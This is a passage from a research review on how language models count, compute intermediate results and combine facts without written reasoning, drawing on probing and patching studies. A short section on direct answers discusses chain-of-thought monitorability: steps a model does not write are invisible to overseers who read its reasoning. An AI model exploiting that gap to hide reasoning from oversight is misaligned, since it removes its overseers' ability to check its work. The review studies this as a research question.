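When a model answered incorrectly, a probe at the answer position still read the true count with 85 to 96% accuracy, compared with about 7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. The lists in this test were made of common words, so the number of tokens again rose with the number of items. The lists of random strings are better evidence that Qwen counts items, because the strings vary in token count and Qwen still got 90% of the 15-item lists right. When Qwen 32B, Gemma 27B and OLMo 32B were asked to write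 out the items before giving the number, their accuracy rose to 97% or higher on lists of 10 to 15 items.

The researchers also tested whether models that make the same error make it for the same reason. Multiplying the output of one late MLP by −0.5 corrected 20% of Qwen 32B's errors on odd-length lists but only 5.5% of Gemma 27B's. Even for Qwen, the change broke more answers (182) than it fixed (84) on the full set of lists.

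### How far current models can count

In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) measured how many identical items each of 205 models can count. They tested each model on lists of increasing length. They define a model's counting capacity as the length that best separates the shorter lists, which it usually counts exactly, from the longer ones, which it usually gets wrong.

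The median capacity was 50 items. The highest was 627, on a test that went up to 3,000. Claude Fable 5 reached 317. As the number of items grew, accuracy typically stayed near 100% and then collapsed within a narrow range. The median capacity rose only 1.6-fold across the release years studied, while the amount of text that models accept grew about 80-fold. Capacity depends on the format. One leading model could count up to 89 copies of the letter "a" separated by commas, but only 19 separated by section signs (§).

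The answers were often off by a large round number. In 32 of its 47 errors beyond the boundary, Gemini 3.7 Flash was exactly 100 too low, which left the last digit correct. The same kind of error was common when it wrote the number in words, so writing out digits did not cause it. GPT-J made similar errors in addition, getting the last digit right but the size of the sum wrong.

Written reasoning did not improve counting overall, though individual models gained or lost a lot. In 77 pairs of configurations that differed only in whether reasoning was on, the median change in capacity was zero, while the median pair used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning. Reasoning helped much more with tracking objects that swap places, raising capacity by a median factor of 4.6 in 13 models, compared with 1.07 for counting. Dai and Fan attribute the difference to what a model can write down. "The ball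 is now in the left box" refers to something the model can find again, but "20 so far" doesn't identify which of many identical items was the twentieth.

They then looked for the count inside six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. A probe could recover it from the last token at every depth they examined. In lists that mixed the target with other items, the count and the total length lay along nearly perpendicular directions. Venkatesh's experiment lacked this control, although the models here are different and much larger.

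Shifting the readable count at the last token had almost no effect on the answer. Shifting it at all the item positions, from the middle layers onward, changed the answer in three of the six models, by 0.2 to 0.5 per unit of shift. These three models use a count spread over the items, not the one that is easy to read at the end of the prompt.

Another experiment replaced the states of the last 8 to 12 items with those from a list of a different length, and the model then continued from the other list's count. The answer exactly matched the prediction in 10 of 13 cases for gpt-oss-20b, 7 of 18 for gpt-oss-120b and 9 of 20 for Gemma 4 26B.

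Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, had already found such a running count. Using patching and a purpose-built tool, CountScope, they showed that individual tokens carry information about how many items have come so far, and that this information can be transferred to another context. Lower layers encode small counts. According to Dai and Fan's summary, the internal counter updates with each item and uses separators such as commas as shortcuts. That would help explain why commas helped Llama 3.2 3B, and why changing the separator can change a model's capacity so much.

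### Counting characters to break a line

Models can learn to count well when predicting ordinary text requires it. Many documents wrap their lines at a fixed width, so a model has to detect when the next word will not fit. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In one example, the lines are at most 50 characters wide and the current line has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs 10 with its space and period, so the model correctly starts a new line.

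The model represents the character count as a position along a curve that winds through six dimensions of the residual stream. Ten sparse features cover the curve, each active over a range such as 35 to 55 characters. Because the curve winds, the model can keep the 150 counts apart without using very large values for the highest ones, as it would have to on a straight line.

The model also uses the curve to compare the count with the line width, which it works out from earlier lines and represents on a similar curve. Some attention heads rotate one curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. These heads attend strongly to the previous line break when the current line is almost full, whatever the width. The gap between the aligned count and width differs from head to head, and together the heads give a good estimate of how many characters remain.

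The model represents the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a simple linear rule can determine whether the word fits. To test this, the researchers replaced only the six-dimensional part of the state with its average for another character count, which changed whether the model broke the line. Removing that part had a large effect only where the next token was a line break.

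The model never sees individual characters, so it has to build the count from the lengths of tokens, which their embeddings encode. Attention heads in the first layer use the previous line break as a reference point and produce roughly

characters so far ≈ 4 × tokens since the line break + correction,

where 4 is about the average length of a token and the correction depends on whether recent tokens are longer or shorter than that. Each head covers a different range, and heads in the next layer sharpen the estimate.

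This count is approximate. Probes for it had a typical error of 5 characters, which the researchers attribute partly to noise in the model's own representation. An error of that size is often small enough for placing a line break correctly, but it would lead to many wrong answers to "How many characters are in this line?". Placing a line break also requires only the lengths of tokens, whereas counting the r's in "strawberry" requires their spelling.

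### Counting in writing

Reasoning helps much more when the items differ and the model can name them. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) hid up to 20 short records about cities in long passages and asked models how many records there were. In passages of 1,000 tokens, the median accuracy of direct answers across 12 groups of models was 100% for 3 records, 30% for 10 and 0% for 20. Written reasoning raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model.

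When Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 E4B answer directly, some of their attention heads spread their attention over all the records at once. When they reason in writing, they list the records one by one, and Shan and colleagues describe three steps:

1. *Retrieve*: attention heads focus on the next record in the passage. Disabling these heads raised the rate at which the model failed to list the next record by 60 percentage points in Qwen and 80 in Gemma, compared with 10 and about 7 for random heads.
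2. *Update*: the state at the end of each listed item keeps track of progress. The researchers copied the state from item 6, for example, to the end of item 5, in lists without written numbers. The model then skipped record 6 and continued with record 7. Such swaps worked in 24 of 30 trials in Qwen and 21 of 30 in Gemma.
3. *Read*: the model takes the total from what it has written. Erasing its internal states for the written list reduced accuracy from 97% to 1% in Qwen and from 70% to 15% in Gemma. Erasing those for the original records made no difference.

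In the second step, the model may be keeping its place in the list instead of counting. The researchers acknowledge that the state copied from item 6 also contains information about record 6 itself. A model that looks for the record after the last one it listed would also continue with record 7.

Progress is much easier to read from the written list than from the passage. In Qwen, a simple classifier identified an item's place in the written list with 98% accuracy, but the same kind of classifier reached only 46% for a record's place in the passage when the model answered directly.

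Written counting can still fail in long passages, because the model has to find every record. If it misses each one independently with probability γ, it gets all N right with probability

(1 − γ)^N.

With γ at 2% and 20 records, this is only 67%.

### Representation or output

Qwen 32B's trouble with short lists of common words is the best evidence for a failure of output. The model can count 15 random strings, and a probe can recover the right number when the model's answer is wrong. Its errors also favor even numbers, which no obvious feature of the input explains. Writing the items out helps, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, since it also gives the model another way to count.

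Errors on larger counts seem to come partly from how models represent those counts. In *Count Me If You Can*, Bai and Mehrotra found that in two models of about 30 billion parameters, the average states for neighboring counts are 3 to 6 times closer together at high counts than at low ones. A probe can still recover the count from these states, but the model has less room for error when it turns them into an answer. Models have the same weakness when they directly count records in long passages.

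Dai and Fan used a probe to estimate a model's internal count of identical items in a list. When the list exceeded the model's capacity, the estimate from the earliest layer they examined still rose with the true count, but more slowly, and the estimate from the last layer fell. They could not recover the exact count from any layer they examined. However, they had fitted the probe to shorter lists, and applying such a probe to longer ones can underestimate what the model represents. When Ait Hou and colleagues trained a probe on lists of up to 10 items, it read every longer list as about 10, although a probe trained on the full range could tell the longer lists apart.

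It is still unclear why small models miscount letters. They lack some knowledge of spelling, which is a failure of representation, but they also answer "1" when a probe can read a different count. To show that the models form this count themselves, researchers would need evidence that the probe is not just summing over separate tokens, and that changing the whole-word count changes the answer. The case of Llama 3.2 1B and the ten apples is also unresolved, because the probe may have read the length of the prompt and removing the late MLP did not restore the right number.

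## Intermediate quantities in word problems answered without written steps

Most word problems take several operations, and the result of one is used in the next. A model that answers without writing out steps cannot read these intermediate results from its own text, and it may or may not compute them internally. For example, a model could reach the answer to the two-step problem "b = 2 + 3, a = b + 1", which is 6, in at least four ways, and these would involve different internal states.

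| Route | What the model holds before it answers | What an intervention should do |
|---|---|---|
| Work out b, then a | A 5, separate from the 2 and the 3 | Replacing the 5 with a 4 changes the answer to 5 |
| Combine all the numbers at once | The 2, 3 and 1 together, then the 6 | Changing any number changes the answer correctly, but there is no 5 to replace |
| Guess from the problem's pattern | Only some of the numbers | Changing a number the guess ignores has no effect |
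| Recall the answer | A code for this particular problem | Changing a number gives the right answer only if the model has also stored the new problem |

The second and fourth routes are hard to tell apart when the numbers are small. Both need all the numbers in one place, and a problem with three single digits and two plus or minus signs has at most 4,000 versions, few enough for a model to store.

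Whether a model needs an intermediate quantity also depends on the operations in the problem. If a problem contains only addition and subtraction, its answer is a sum of signed numbers (here 2 + 3 + 1), which a model can add in any order without computing the 5. Skipping the intermediate quantity is harder with multiplication. To get (4 + 5) × 3 without computing the 9, a model would have to compute 4 × 3 and 5 × 3 and add the results.

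Claude 3.5 Haiku does seem to use the 9 in this calculation. In Lindsey and colleagues' graph, the features for 4+5 feed into the 27, while the model suppresses 9 as an answer. This fits the first route, but the evidence is a single prompt with small numbers.

### Middle steps in chains of additions

In *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?*, Yu (2024) looked for intermediate results in longer chains, such as E=8, D=E−5, C=D+2, B=C+5, A=B−1. Yu told Qwen2.5-72B to answer immediately and trained probes to read each value at the last token of the prompt. The probes could read the first value (8 in this example) and the final answer (9) in the later layers, but hardly any of the values in between, especially in longer chains. The model still solved 83.2% of four-step problems and 65.2% of five-step ones.

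The result was different for a version of Mistral 7B trained with implicit chain-of-thought, a method that gradually deletes the written steps during training. Bai and colleagues later used the same method for multiplication. The values became readable in order, one after another. In longer chains the steps occurred in later layers, and in five-step problems the model ran out of layers before it reached the last two steps. Its accuracy fell from 78.2% on three-step problems to 4.8% on five-step ones.

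Yu suspects that the prompted model relies on experience to guess the answer. The model could instead have added the signed numbers, 8 − 5 + 2 + 5 − 1, without computing any of the intermediate values. Or it could have kept a running total at earlier tokens, which Yu did not probe.

The order of the equations should matter little to a model that collects the signed numbers and adds them at the end, but a model that keeps a running total from left to right should do worse when the starting value comes last. When Yu reversed the order, Qwen's accuracy on five-step problems fell from 65.2% to 14.9%. This suggests that Qwen does some of the calculation at earlier tokens, although the reversed layout may also be less familiar to it. The trained Mistral's accuracy fell even more, from 78.2% to 13.7% on three-step problems. Qwen models that wrote out their steps solved nearly all the problems in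 either order.

### Three numbers combined at the last token

Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, tested whether a model needs a running total at earlier tokens. They gave Llama 3 8B problems such as "42 + 20 - 15" and restricted what its 32 layers could do:

1. In the first 15 layers, no token receives information about the other numbers. The researchers replace each token's state with its average over many problems that have the same token in the same place. The state at the 20 can still reflect that this is the second of three numbers, but it cannot contain 62.
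2. In the next two layers, the last token can read from all the others, and no other token can.
3. In the remaining 15 layers, the last token has to finish the calculation from what it has collected.

On sums of three numbers from 0 to 100, the restricted model solved 99.5% of the problems that the full model solved. Its performance collapsed when the first stage was extended by one layer. Five of the middle stage's 64 attention heads were enough for 95.5% accuracy, and three of those five attend to the first, second and third numbers, one head to each.

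Llama 3 8B can therefore add three numbers without forming the sum of the first two before the last token. The full model might still form that sum earlier without needing it, but it seems to work in much the same way, because cutting the last token's attention to the other tokens in only the first of the two middle-stage layers also sharply reduced its accuracy. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026), AI agents examined ten components of this circuit and also found the heads that transfer the numbers, though the agents may have been exposed to the published account.

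The experiment doesn't show whether, at the last token, the model adds two of the numbers and then the third, or combines all three at once. The logit lens shows the right answer from around layer 24, so the model has several layers in which it could do either.

The finding also does not extend to word problems. On prompts of the form "The sum of A and B is", the restricted model solved everything the full model did. It solved only 0.5% of what the full model solved when the same sum was written as a story about John's and Jane's cookies, and 0.1% when it was written as a line of Python code. Even a story with two numbers thus needs more exchange between tokens than a bare sum of three numbers. Mamidanna and colleagues think the restricted model lacks the parts that interpret language and code.

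### Whether sub-answers exist before the model writes them

Kudo and colleagues base their claim that models work out sub-answers only while writing their reasoning on results from nine models, not just Qwen2.5-7B. On problems of the form "A=1+B, B=2+3; A=?", their probes predicted the value of B with 29 to 67% accuracy before the written steps began and at least 95% during them. For A, accuracy was 18 to 26% before and at least 93% during.

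Their patching experiments support this. In Qwen2.5-7B, replacing states within the written steps often changed the final answer, but replacing states within the problem had little effect. The written "B=5" depended on the "B=2+3" the model had just written, and hardly at all on the same equation in the problem.

However, these written steps repeat the equation before solving it. The model can compute B from that copy, so the experiment might not detect a B that it had already computed while reading. The patching shows that the model relies on written steps when it has them, but it cannot show what the model does when it has to answer at once.

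Merin re-tested the claim for direct answers in Qwen2.5-7B, which solved 69% of random problems of this kind without written steps. A standard probe predicted b from the last token of the prompt with 58% accuracy, compared with 20% for always guessing the most common value. The probe could have been detecting an early sub-answer or only reading copies of the inputs, which his earlier tests had shown can be enough for a probe to succeed. He therefore replaced whole states instead of relying on the probe.

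Suppose a model is solving a = 1 + b, b = 3 + 2, and a researcher has stored its internal states from solving a = 2 + b, b = 2 + 2. Both answers are 6. Five tokens lie between the end of b's equation and where the model produces its answer. The researcher replaces the states at all five tokens, in every layer, with those from the second problem. If these positions carried the value of b, the model would now add the second problem's 4 to the first problem's 1 and answer 5, which is wrong for both problems.

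This happened in 0.2 to 0.3% of pairs, depending on which number in b's equation differed. Replacing the state at that number's token produced the predicted answer in 88 to 90% of pairs. The model therefore does not carry b by itself from its equation to the answer, at least on problems it solves correctly. It may form a weak version of b within the equation, because when only the first number differed, replacing the state at the second changed the answer as predicted in about 6% of pairs.

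Pairs with equal answers cannot show whether the model has already calculated the answer, 6, and is storing it. Merin therefore repeated the test on pairs with the same first number and different answers. Replacing the five states produced the other problem's answer in about 8% of pairs, too many to ignore but fewer than the 10% he had required in advance. Most of the effect came from the "=" directly before the answer. The model may begin to calculate the answer slightly early, or the "=" may hold copies of the numbers.

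Apart from this weak signal, the calculation happens in the late layers. The number tokens affected the answer until layer 22 of 28 and had almost no effect after that, much as in a model that collects the numbers and combines them at the end. In the two-hop questions about capitals, by contrast, the same model already represented the country at the city's token by layer 4. Merin points out that a model using a memorized table of answers could also collect the numbers late, so the second and fourth routes both remain possible.

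The result supports Kudo and colleagues' claim about the sub-answer, which their probes could not have established. It covers only one model, single-digit numbers and one order of equations, with the equation for b last. Order mattered a lot in Yu's experiment, so a model that reads b's equation first might form the sub-answer earlier. When the model writes its steps, the tests cannot show whether it already had the value of b.

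### An unwritten total in a looped model

A looped model has another possible place for intermediate results. Ouro-1.4B runs the same layers up to four times before it produces a token, and one hope is that the extra loops can replace written reasoning. When it answers GSM8K problems directly, it gets 6.5% right with one loop and 23% with all four. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the second loop, which also raises scores on benchmarks without arithmetic, so the scores alone do not show that the model uses the loops for intermediate steps.

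Merin looked for an intermediate result in problems such as "Maya has 30 stickers, gets 30 more and uses 13," where the model answers 47 without writing the total of 60. In the model's state just before the last digit of the answer, he found a small signal that followed the sum when Maya received stickers and the difference when someone took them from her. His ratio for this pattern was 0.63, above the 0.30 he required. It stayed above a recalculated minimum after he removed the effects of carrying and borrowing.

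That still does not show that Ouro computed 60 as a step toward 47. If a state contains the answer and the last number, the total can be calculated from them, since 47 + 13 is 60. The end of the sentence about the second 30 avoids this ambiguity, because the model has not yet read the 13. No running total was detectable there, and replacing the whole state at that point did not change the answer.

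Replacing the part of the later state that encodes the total changed the answer as predicted in about 4% of pairs. Replacing a random part did so in 0.3%, and replacing the part that encodes the answer did so in 91%. These results don't settle whether Ouro uses the total at all. The signal for the total accounts for less than 1% of the variation that remains after removing copies of the inputs, so intervening on it could easily miss a real effect.

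### Moving a written solution into a direct answer

Small models solve far fewer ordinary word problems when they answer directly than when they write out the steps. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) measured this difference on GSM8K in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*. Llama 3.1 8B solved 8.7% of the problems directly and 84.6% with written steps, while Qwen2.5 7B solved 19.8% directly and 89.2% with written steps.

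Mehrafarin and colleagues then asked whether a single state from a written solution could close the gap. They let the model write out its reasoning, took its state at one token, and inserted that state at the end of a prompt asking for a direct answer to the same question. The model then continued from there. For more than 99% of the questions, at least one such patch led to the correct answer, including some questions that the written solution had got wrong. They conclude that single states can hold enough information to solve the problem.

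The 99% figure is less surprising given the number of attempts. The experiment covered every token of the solution at about half of the layers, so a 150-token solution allowed some 2,400 patches, and only one had to succeed. Random vectors of the same size also worked in 20.7% of the cases where a real state had worked.

The successful patches may also work mainly by making the model start explaining, since their states come from the middle of an explanation. The new written steps, rather than a result delivered by the patch, would then solve the problem. In Llama, states from verbs succeeded 41.8% of the time, compared with 19.2% for the results of calculations and 13.2% for the numbers that went into them. States from the first quarter of the solution succeeded more often than those from the last (33.6% against 22.0%), although most of the calculation is complete by the last quarter. After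 a patch from a verb or a noun, the model often wrote out its reasoning despite the instruction not to. Patches from mathematical tokens more often led to short answers, which were rarely right.

The experiment therefore provides little evidence about intermediate quantities in a direct answer. To test for them, researchers would have to make the model write only the final number after the patch.

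### How much current models solve directly

Large models can now answer much harder problems without written steps. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) gave Claude Opus 4.5 relatively easy problems from mathematics competitions and made it answer immediately. It solved 45% of them, and 51% when meaningless text such as "Filler: 1 2 3 …" was added between the problem and the answer. This difference is far too large to be chance. Repeating the problem also helped recent models.

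The ability to benefit from filler tokens is new. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from them on common benchmarks, but notes that larger models might benefit.

Filler tokens contain no information about the problem, but each one passes through all the model's layers, where it can be used to process the problem. The extra positions let a model do more work in parallel but do not add layers between the problem and the answer, so they should help more with collecting and combining many numbers than with a long chain of dependent steps. Repeating the problem could also help because a model reads from left to right, and in the second copy it can interpret "a = b + 1" having already seen the equation for b.

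Accuracy barely changed when Greenblatt varied how the prompt described the filler. It was 50.4% with no explanation and 51.1% with a prompt describing the filler as a distraction. The filler's benefit is therefore unlikely to come from wording that hints the question needs care, but this result does not show what the model computes at the extra positions.

Pretraining seems to drive much of the progress. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studies direct answers because people who supervise a model by reading its written reasoning cannot see steps that it does not write. It relates them to *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts ordinary text:

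perplexity = exp(−average of log p),

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always hesitated between eight equally likely tokens would have a perplexity of 8. OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining reason better without written steps, and that some changes of architecture help too.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of a strong correlation and urges all leading developers to publish how perplexity relates to the length of the tasks their models can do without written reasoning. The post also notes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped model. If so, the question that Ouro-1.4B left open, whether extra loops produce intermediate results that the model then uses, also applies to one of the strongest models in use.

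Better pretraining could raise a model's score on problems answered without written steps by giving it more reliable intermediate steps, a greater ability to combine many numbers at once, or a larger store of familiar problems. A correlation between this score and perplexity does not show which of these is responsible.

The studies that could distinguish these possibilities used much weaker models, most of them with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They also used mainly problems with only addition and subtraction, where intermediate results are least necessary. Outside researchers cannot record or replace the internal states of Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-6 Astra, but they could apply Merin's replacement test to the largest open models, using problems such as (4 + 5) × 3, where working out the 9 would help a model much more.

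## Combining two facts: tests that rule out shortcuts

The prompt of a word problem supplies the numbers. A two-hop question such as "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" also requires the model to recall the facts: John Lennon performed the song, and his spouse was Yoko Ono. Models often know both facts but get the combined question wrong when they answer directly. Press and colleagues (2023) measured this failure as the *compositionality gap*, the share of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong among those for which it knows both facts:

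gap = 1 − (both facts and the two-hop answer right) / (both facts right).

If a model knows both facts behind 200 questions and answers 120 of those questions correctly, the gap is 40%.

Press and colleagues found that larger models did not close the gap, but *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) reports some progress in newer models on four kinds of two-step tasks. In Llama 3, the gap fell from 72% at 1 billion parameters to 39% at 405 billion, though the 405-billion model did no better than the 70-billion one. Written reasoning made a larger difference in one comparison, where the gap was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, a reasoning model of the same generation.

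The gap can overstate how often a model fails to combine facts because, as *Composition Collapse* (2026) argues, it also includes failures caused by unstable recall. If a model recalls each fact 90% of the time, it would recall both again on only 81% of the two-hop questions, so the gap would be 19% even if it combined facts perfectly. Shortcuts shrink the gap, because they let a model answer correctly without combining the facts.

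### Shortcuts and how to remove them

A model can answer without using the bridge entity if the starting entity and the answer appear together in its training text. Articles about *Imagine* often mention Yoko Ono, so the model could link the song to her without using the fact that Lennon performed it.

A model can also give the most common answer for the relation. For example, when asked for the official language of the country where a film director was born, a model that answers "English" for every director will often be right.

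In other questions, the first phrase is a familiar name for the bridge entity. Many texts introduce Andrew Johnson as the 17th US president, so a model asked "On what day of the month was the 17th US president born?" may treat "the 17th US president" as another name for him. It then has to look up only his date of birth, although the question appears to require two facts.

In November 2024, researchers released a set of questions designed to exclude shortcuts. They dropped questions whose start and answer might have appeared together in training text, and questions that models could guess or answer from a partial match between names. On the remaining questions, the best models of the time combined the facts directly in about 80% of cases when the bridge entity was a country, but in only about 5% when it was a year. A question with a year as its bridge might ask which country hosted the Summer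 Olympics in the year a certain person was born. Models did much better when they wrote out the steps.

At the end of 2024, the best evidence suggested that models could combine only certain kinds of facts without shortcuts, so an average score on such a test depends heavily on the mix of questions. The filtering was also imperfect because most developers do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot check which names appear together in it.

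### Invented facts

Invented facts cannot have appeared together in earlier training text. In *The Two-Hop Curse*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught models that a character called Russ is married to Hay and, in a separate training document, that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then asked the models which city Russ's spouse was born in.

They created 693 such chains. For 450 of them, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer, both with and without written steps, so the models could learn to combine facts. For the other 243, the training data included only the two single facts, and the researchers tested the models on the two-hop questions. Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o all learned the single facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out the steps, but their direct answers were no better than chance.

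Accuracy could miss partial progress, such as a model ranking the right city second, so the researchers also measured the probability that the two open models gave to the right answer. The models gave it about the same probability as an answer taken at random from another question, which means they had made no measurable progress toward combining the facts.

Llama 3 8B did give some correct direct answers when both facts were in the prompt or in the same training document. But training on both facts in one document may teach the model to link Russ to Showing directly, which is the first kind of shortcut.

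Balesni and colleagues also tested nine leading models on real facts. When the models answered without writing out steps, they got every question wrong in more than half of the categories. The researchers concluded that language models lack a general ability to combine two facts internally, and called the complete failure to combine separately learned facts the "two-hop curse".

They later revised the paper, dropped the "curse" from its title and reached a different conclusion. In a new experiment, they invented only the first fact. For example, they taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional person's favorite programming language is Scala, then asked who created that person's favorite language. The model could already name Martin Odersky as Scala's creator. Across 17 sets of such facts, it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly, compared with almost none when both facts were invented.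 It had learned only about 65% of the real second facts, so its score was nearly a third of what it would have achieved by combining the facts perfectly.

No shortcut can explain this result, because the fictional people appear nowhere in the original training text. The revised paper therefore concludes that models can combine facts internally. It adds that tests can make a model look better than it is if they use real facts, or worse if they use invented ones.

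### Why two invented facts are harder than one

Experiments on small models suggest that the difficulty lies in the second fact. According to *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), Ye and colleagues (2025) found that a model can use a first fact that never appeared in a two-hop question during training, but can use a second fact only if it appeared in training as the second step of such a question. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which models succeed reliably when the second step resembles their training data and always fail when it does not.

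This would explain both results with invented facts. Ordinary text probably contains many sentences that require a reader to get from a description of Scala to a fact about it, but no training text used Hay's birthplace as the second step of a longer chain.

Making facts usable in this way seems to take a lot of model capacity and training data. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* compares how much information models of different sizes can store. The results suggest that a model has to learn each fact twice to answer two-hop questions directly, but only once if it writes out the steps. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues trained small models from scratch on chains of two, three and four facts. The training data the models needed grew exponentially with the number of facts in the chain, and the number of layers they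 needed grew linearly.

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, instead blames the way fine-tuning stores the first fact. Shi taught three models (7 to 8 billion parameters) altered facts, such as a new country of citizenship for a person, and then asked them who that country's head of state is. Altered facts also guard against shortcuts, because any association from the original training text leads to the old answer.

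Before the change, the models answered 51 to 54% of such questions correctly. After ordinary fine-tuning, they stated the new fact at least 97% of the time but answered only about 30% of the two-hop questions correctly. Many of the wrong answers were the bridge entity, such as "Japan" in place of the head of state.

Shi then added a term to the training objective:

‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖².

Here h is the model's internal state at the end of a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of [person's name]", and e is the original model's state when it reads "Japan" in a neutral sentence. Making this term small makes the model process the phrase much as it processes the country's name. With this change, the models answered 62 to 71% of the two-hop questions, a higher share than with their original facts.

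This is good evidence that the models could already use the second fact and that ordinary fine-tuning had left the first in an unsuitable form. It is weaker evidence that they can work out a bridge entity unaided, because the added term teaches them to treat a description as another name for that entity, much as "17th US president" works as a name for Andrew Johnson. The second facts also came from pretraining, so the experiment does not show whether the method would work for Russ and Hay.

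### Real facts in the strongest models

By January 2026, the strongest models could combine many unrelated facts from memory. A new set of questions chained real facts through numbers, as in "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon, but few texts are likely to mention Tesla and radon together. The set also left out descriptions that work as names, and each type of question had so many possible answers that always giving the most common one would score less than 5%.

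The table gives the percentage of direct answers that were correct. The filler was the numbers from 1 to 300, placed after the question. Meaningless text like this also helps recent models with mathematics.

| Model | Two-hop, no filler | Two-hop, filler | Three-hop, no filler | Three-hop, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 | 60 | 18 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17 | 31 | 5 | 7 |

GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions and 3.9% of the three-hop questions correctly. On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance. Claude Opus 4.5 knew 99.7% of the single facts and solved 96.8% of the questions when it could reason in writing, so missing knowledge cannot explain most of its failures.

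Gemini's scores may be inflated, because users cannot switch off its reasoning. The tester supplied the beginning of each response to make the model answer at once, limited responses to 20 tokens and counted any response with visible reasoning as wrong. The service that ran the model might still have hidden some reasoning, and the tester put the chance that this greatly inflated the scores at a little under 10%. Gemini's failure on four-hop questions makes such inflation less likely, since a model that wrote out hidden steps should have solved many of those questions too.

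Chaining facts is harder than adding two recalled numbers. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 were right in all 128 attempts when asked for the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death. They were also asked for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. With filler, Gemini was right 80% of the time and Opus 4.5 never was. On larger sets of similar questions, Gemini's accuracy fell from 89% for sums to 36% when it had to name the element, and Opus 4.5's fell from 86% to 7%. A model can recall the two numbers in a sum at the same time, but it must add them before it can look up the element.

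Newer models have improved further. GPT-6 Astra is much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at answering multi-hop questions without written reasoning, but it still does badly on some.

### Facts in memory and facts in the prompt

Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitHop*, compared the two sources of facts directly. They built chains of up to six facts from Wikidata, a public database, with questions such as "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?" To limit shortcuts, they removed chains in which the database directly linked two items that were not neighbors in the chain, or in which an earlier item's name contained a later item's name. They tested each model only on chains whose individual facts it could recall.

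In another version, the prompt stated the facts but gave every person, film and place an invented name, so the model could not rely on memory. The prompt also contained 16 other chains with the same relations, which forced the model to follow the right one from its start.

DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, three leading open models, answered 37 to 64% of the two-hop questions from memory and 100% when the facts were in the prompt. Accuracy fell on longer chains in both cases. From memory, the models answered at most 12% of questions that needed four or more facts. With the facts in the prompt, they answered at least 94% of questions that needed three facts, but 4 to 29% of those that needed six.

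The scores from memory may still partly reflect shortcuts. "The director of *Jaws*" is almost a name for Steven Spielberg, and two items can appear together in many texts without being directly linked in Wikidata. The chains through numbers are a stricter test against such shortcuts, so the similar scores of Gemini 3 Pro and the best open model do not mean that the two models are equally good at combining facts.

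Models sometimes struggle to combine facts even when the prompt contains them. Detkov and colleagues also gave models a list of random connections among 50 to 60 points. The three models could name a direct neighbor of a point 99 to 100% of the time, but a point exactly two connections away only 9 to 40% of the time. With an average of three connections per point, a random choice would be right about 14% of the time, so the lowest score is no better than guessing. The Wikidata questions may be easier because they name the relation to follow at each step. With the random list, the model has to choose among several similar paths and also rule out direct neighbors.

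Smaller models struggle with an even simpler task. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained 64 models of up to 8 billion parameters from scratch on 1 to 2 trillion tokens. The prompt gave three people's birth years and then matched three other people to them, as in "Ann was born in 1987" and "Bob was born in the same year as Ann". The model had to complete "Bob was born in the year of".

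With three years to choose from, guessing is right 33.3% of the time. Nearly all the models scored within 5 percentage points of that, although they almost always answered correctly when the prompt stated the person's year directly. Only the Transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, did better, at about 50%. Most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements.

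### How far the results agree

The guessing baseline makes some of these scores look closer than they are. If a model solves a share s of the questions and guesses on the rest with a success rate of g, its accuracy is a = s + (1 − s)g, and therefore

s = (a − g) / (1 − g).

The 8-billion-parameter Transformers had an accuracy of 50%, but they solved only about 25% of the questions without guessing. Correcting for guesses hardly changes Gemini's 60%, because guessing adds less than 5% on the questions it was given.

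Scale and training probably explain much of the difference between Allen-Zhu's models and the leading open models, which also read their facts from the prompt. The leading models are much larger, and their developers trained them further after pretraining. Size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Llama 3 8B is only as large as Allen-Zhu's biggest models, but it learned from far more text and could combine some invented facts in the prompt. The tasks differ, so these results cannot separate the effects of size, training data and later training.

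Performance also depends on where the facts come from. In the same experiments, models did best when the facts were in the prompt. They did better with one invented fact and one real one than with two invented facts that they had learned separately. A score on one kind of question is therefore a poor guide to performance on the others.

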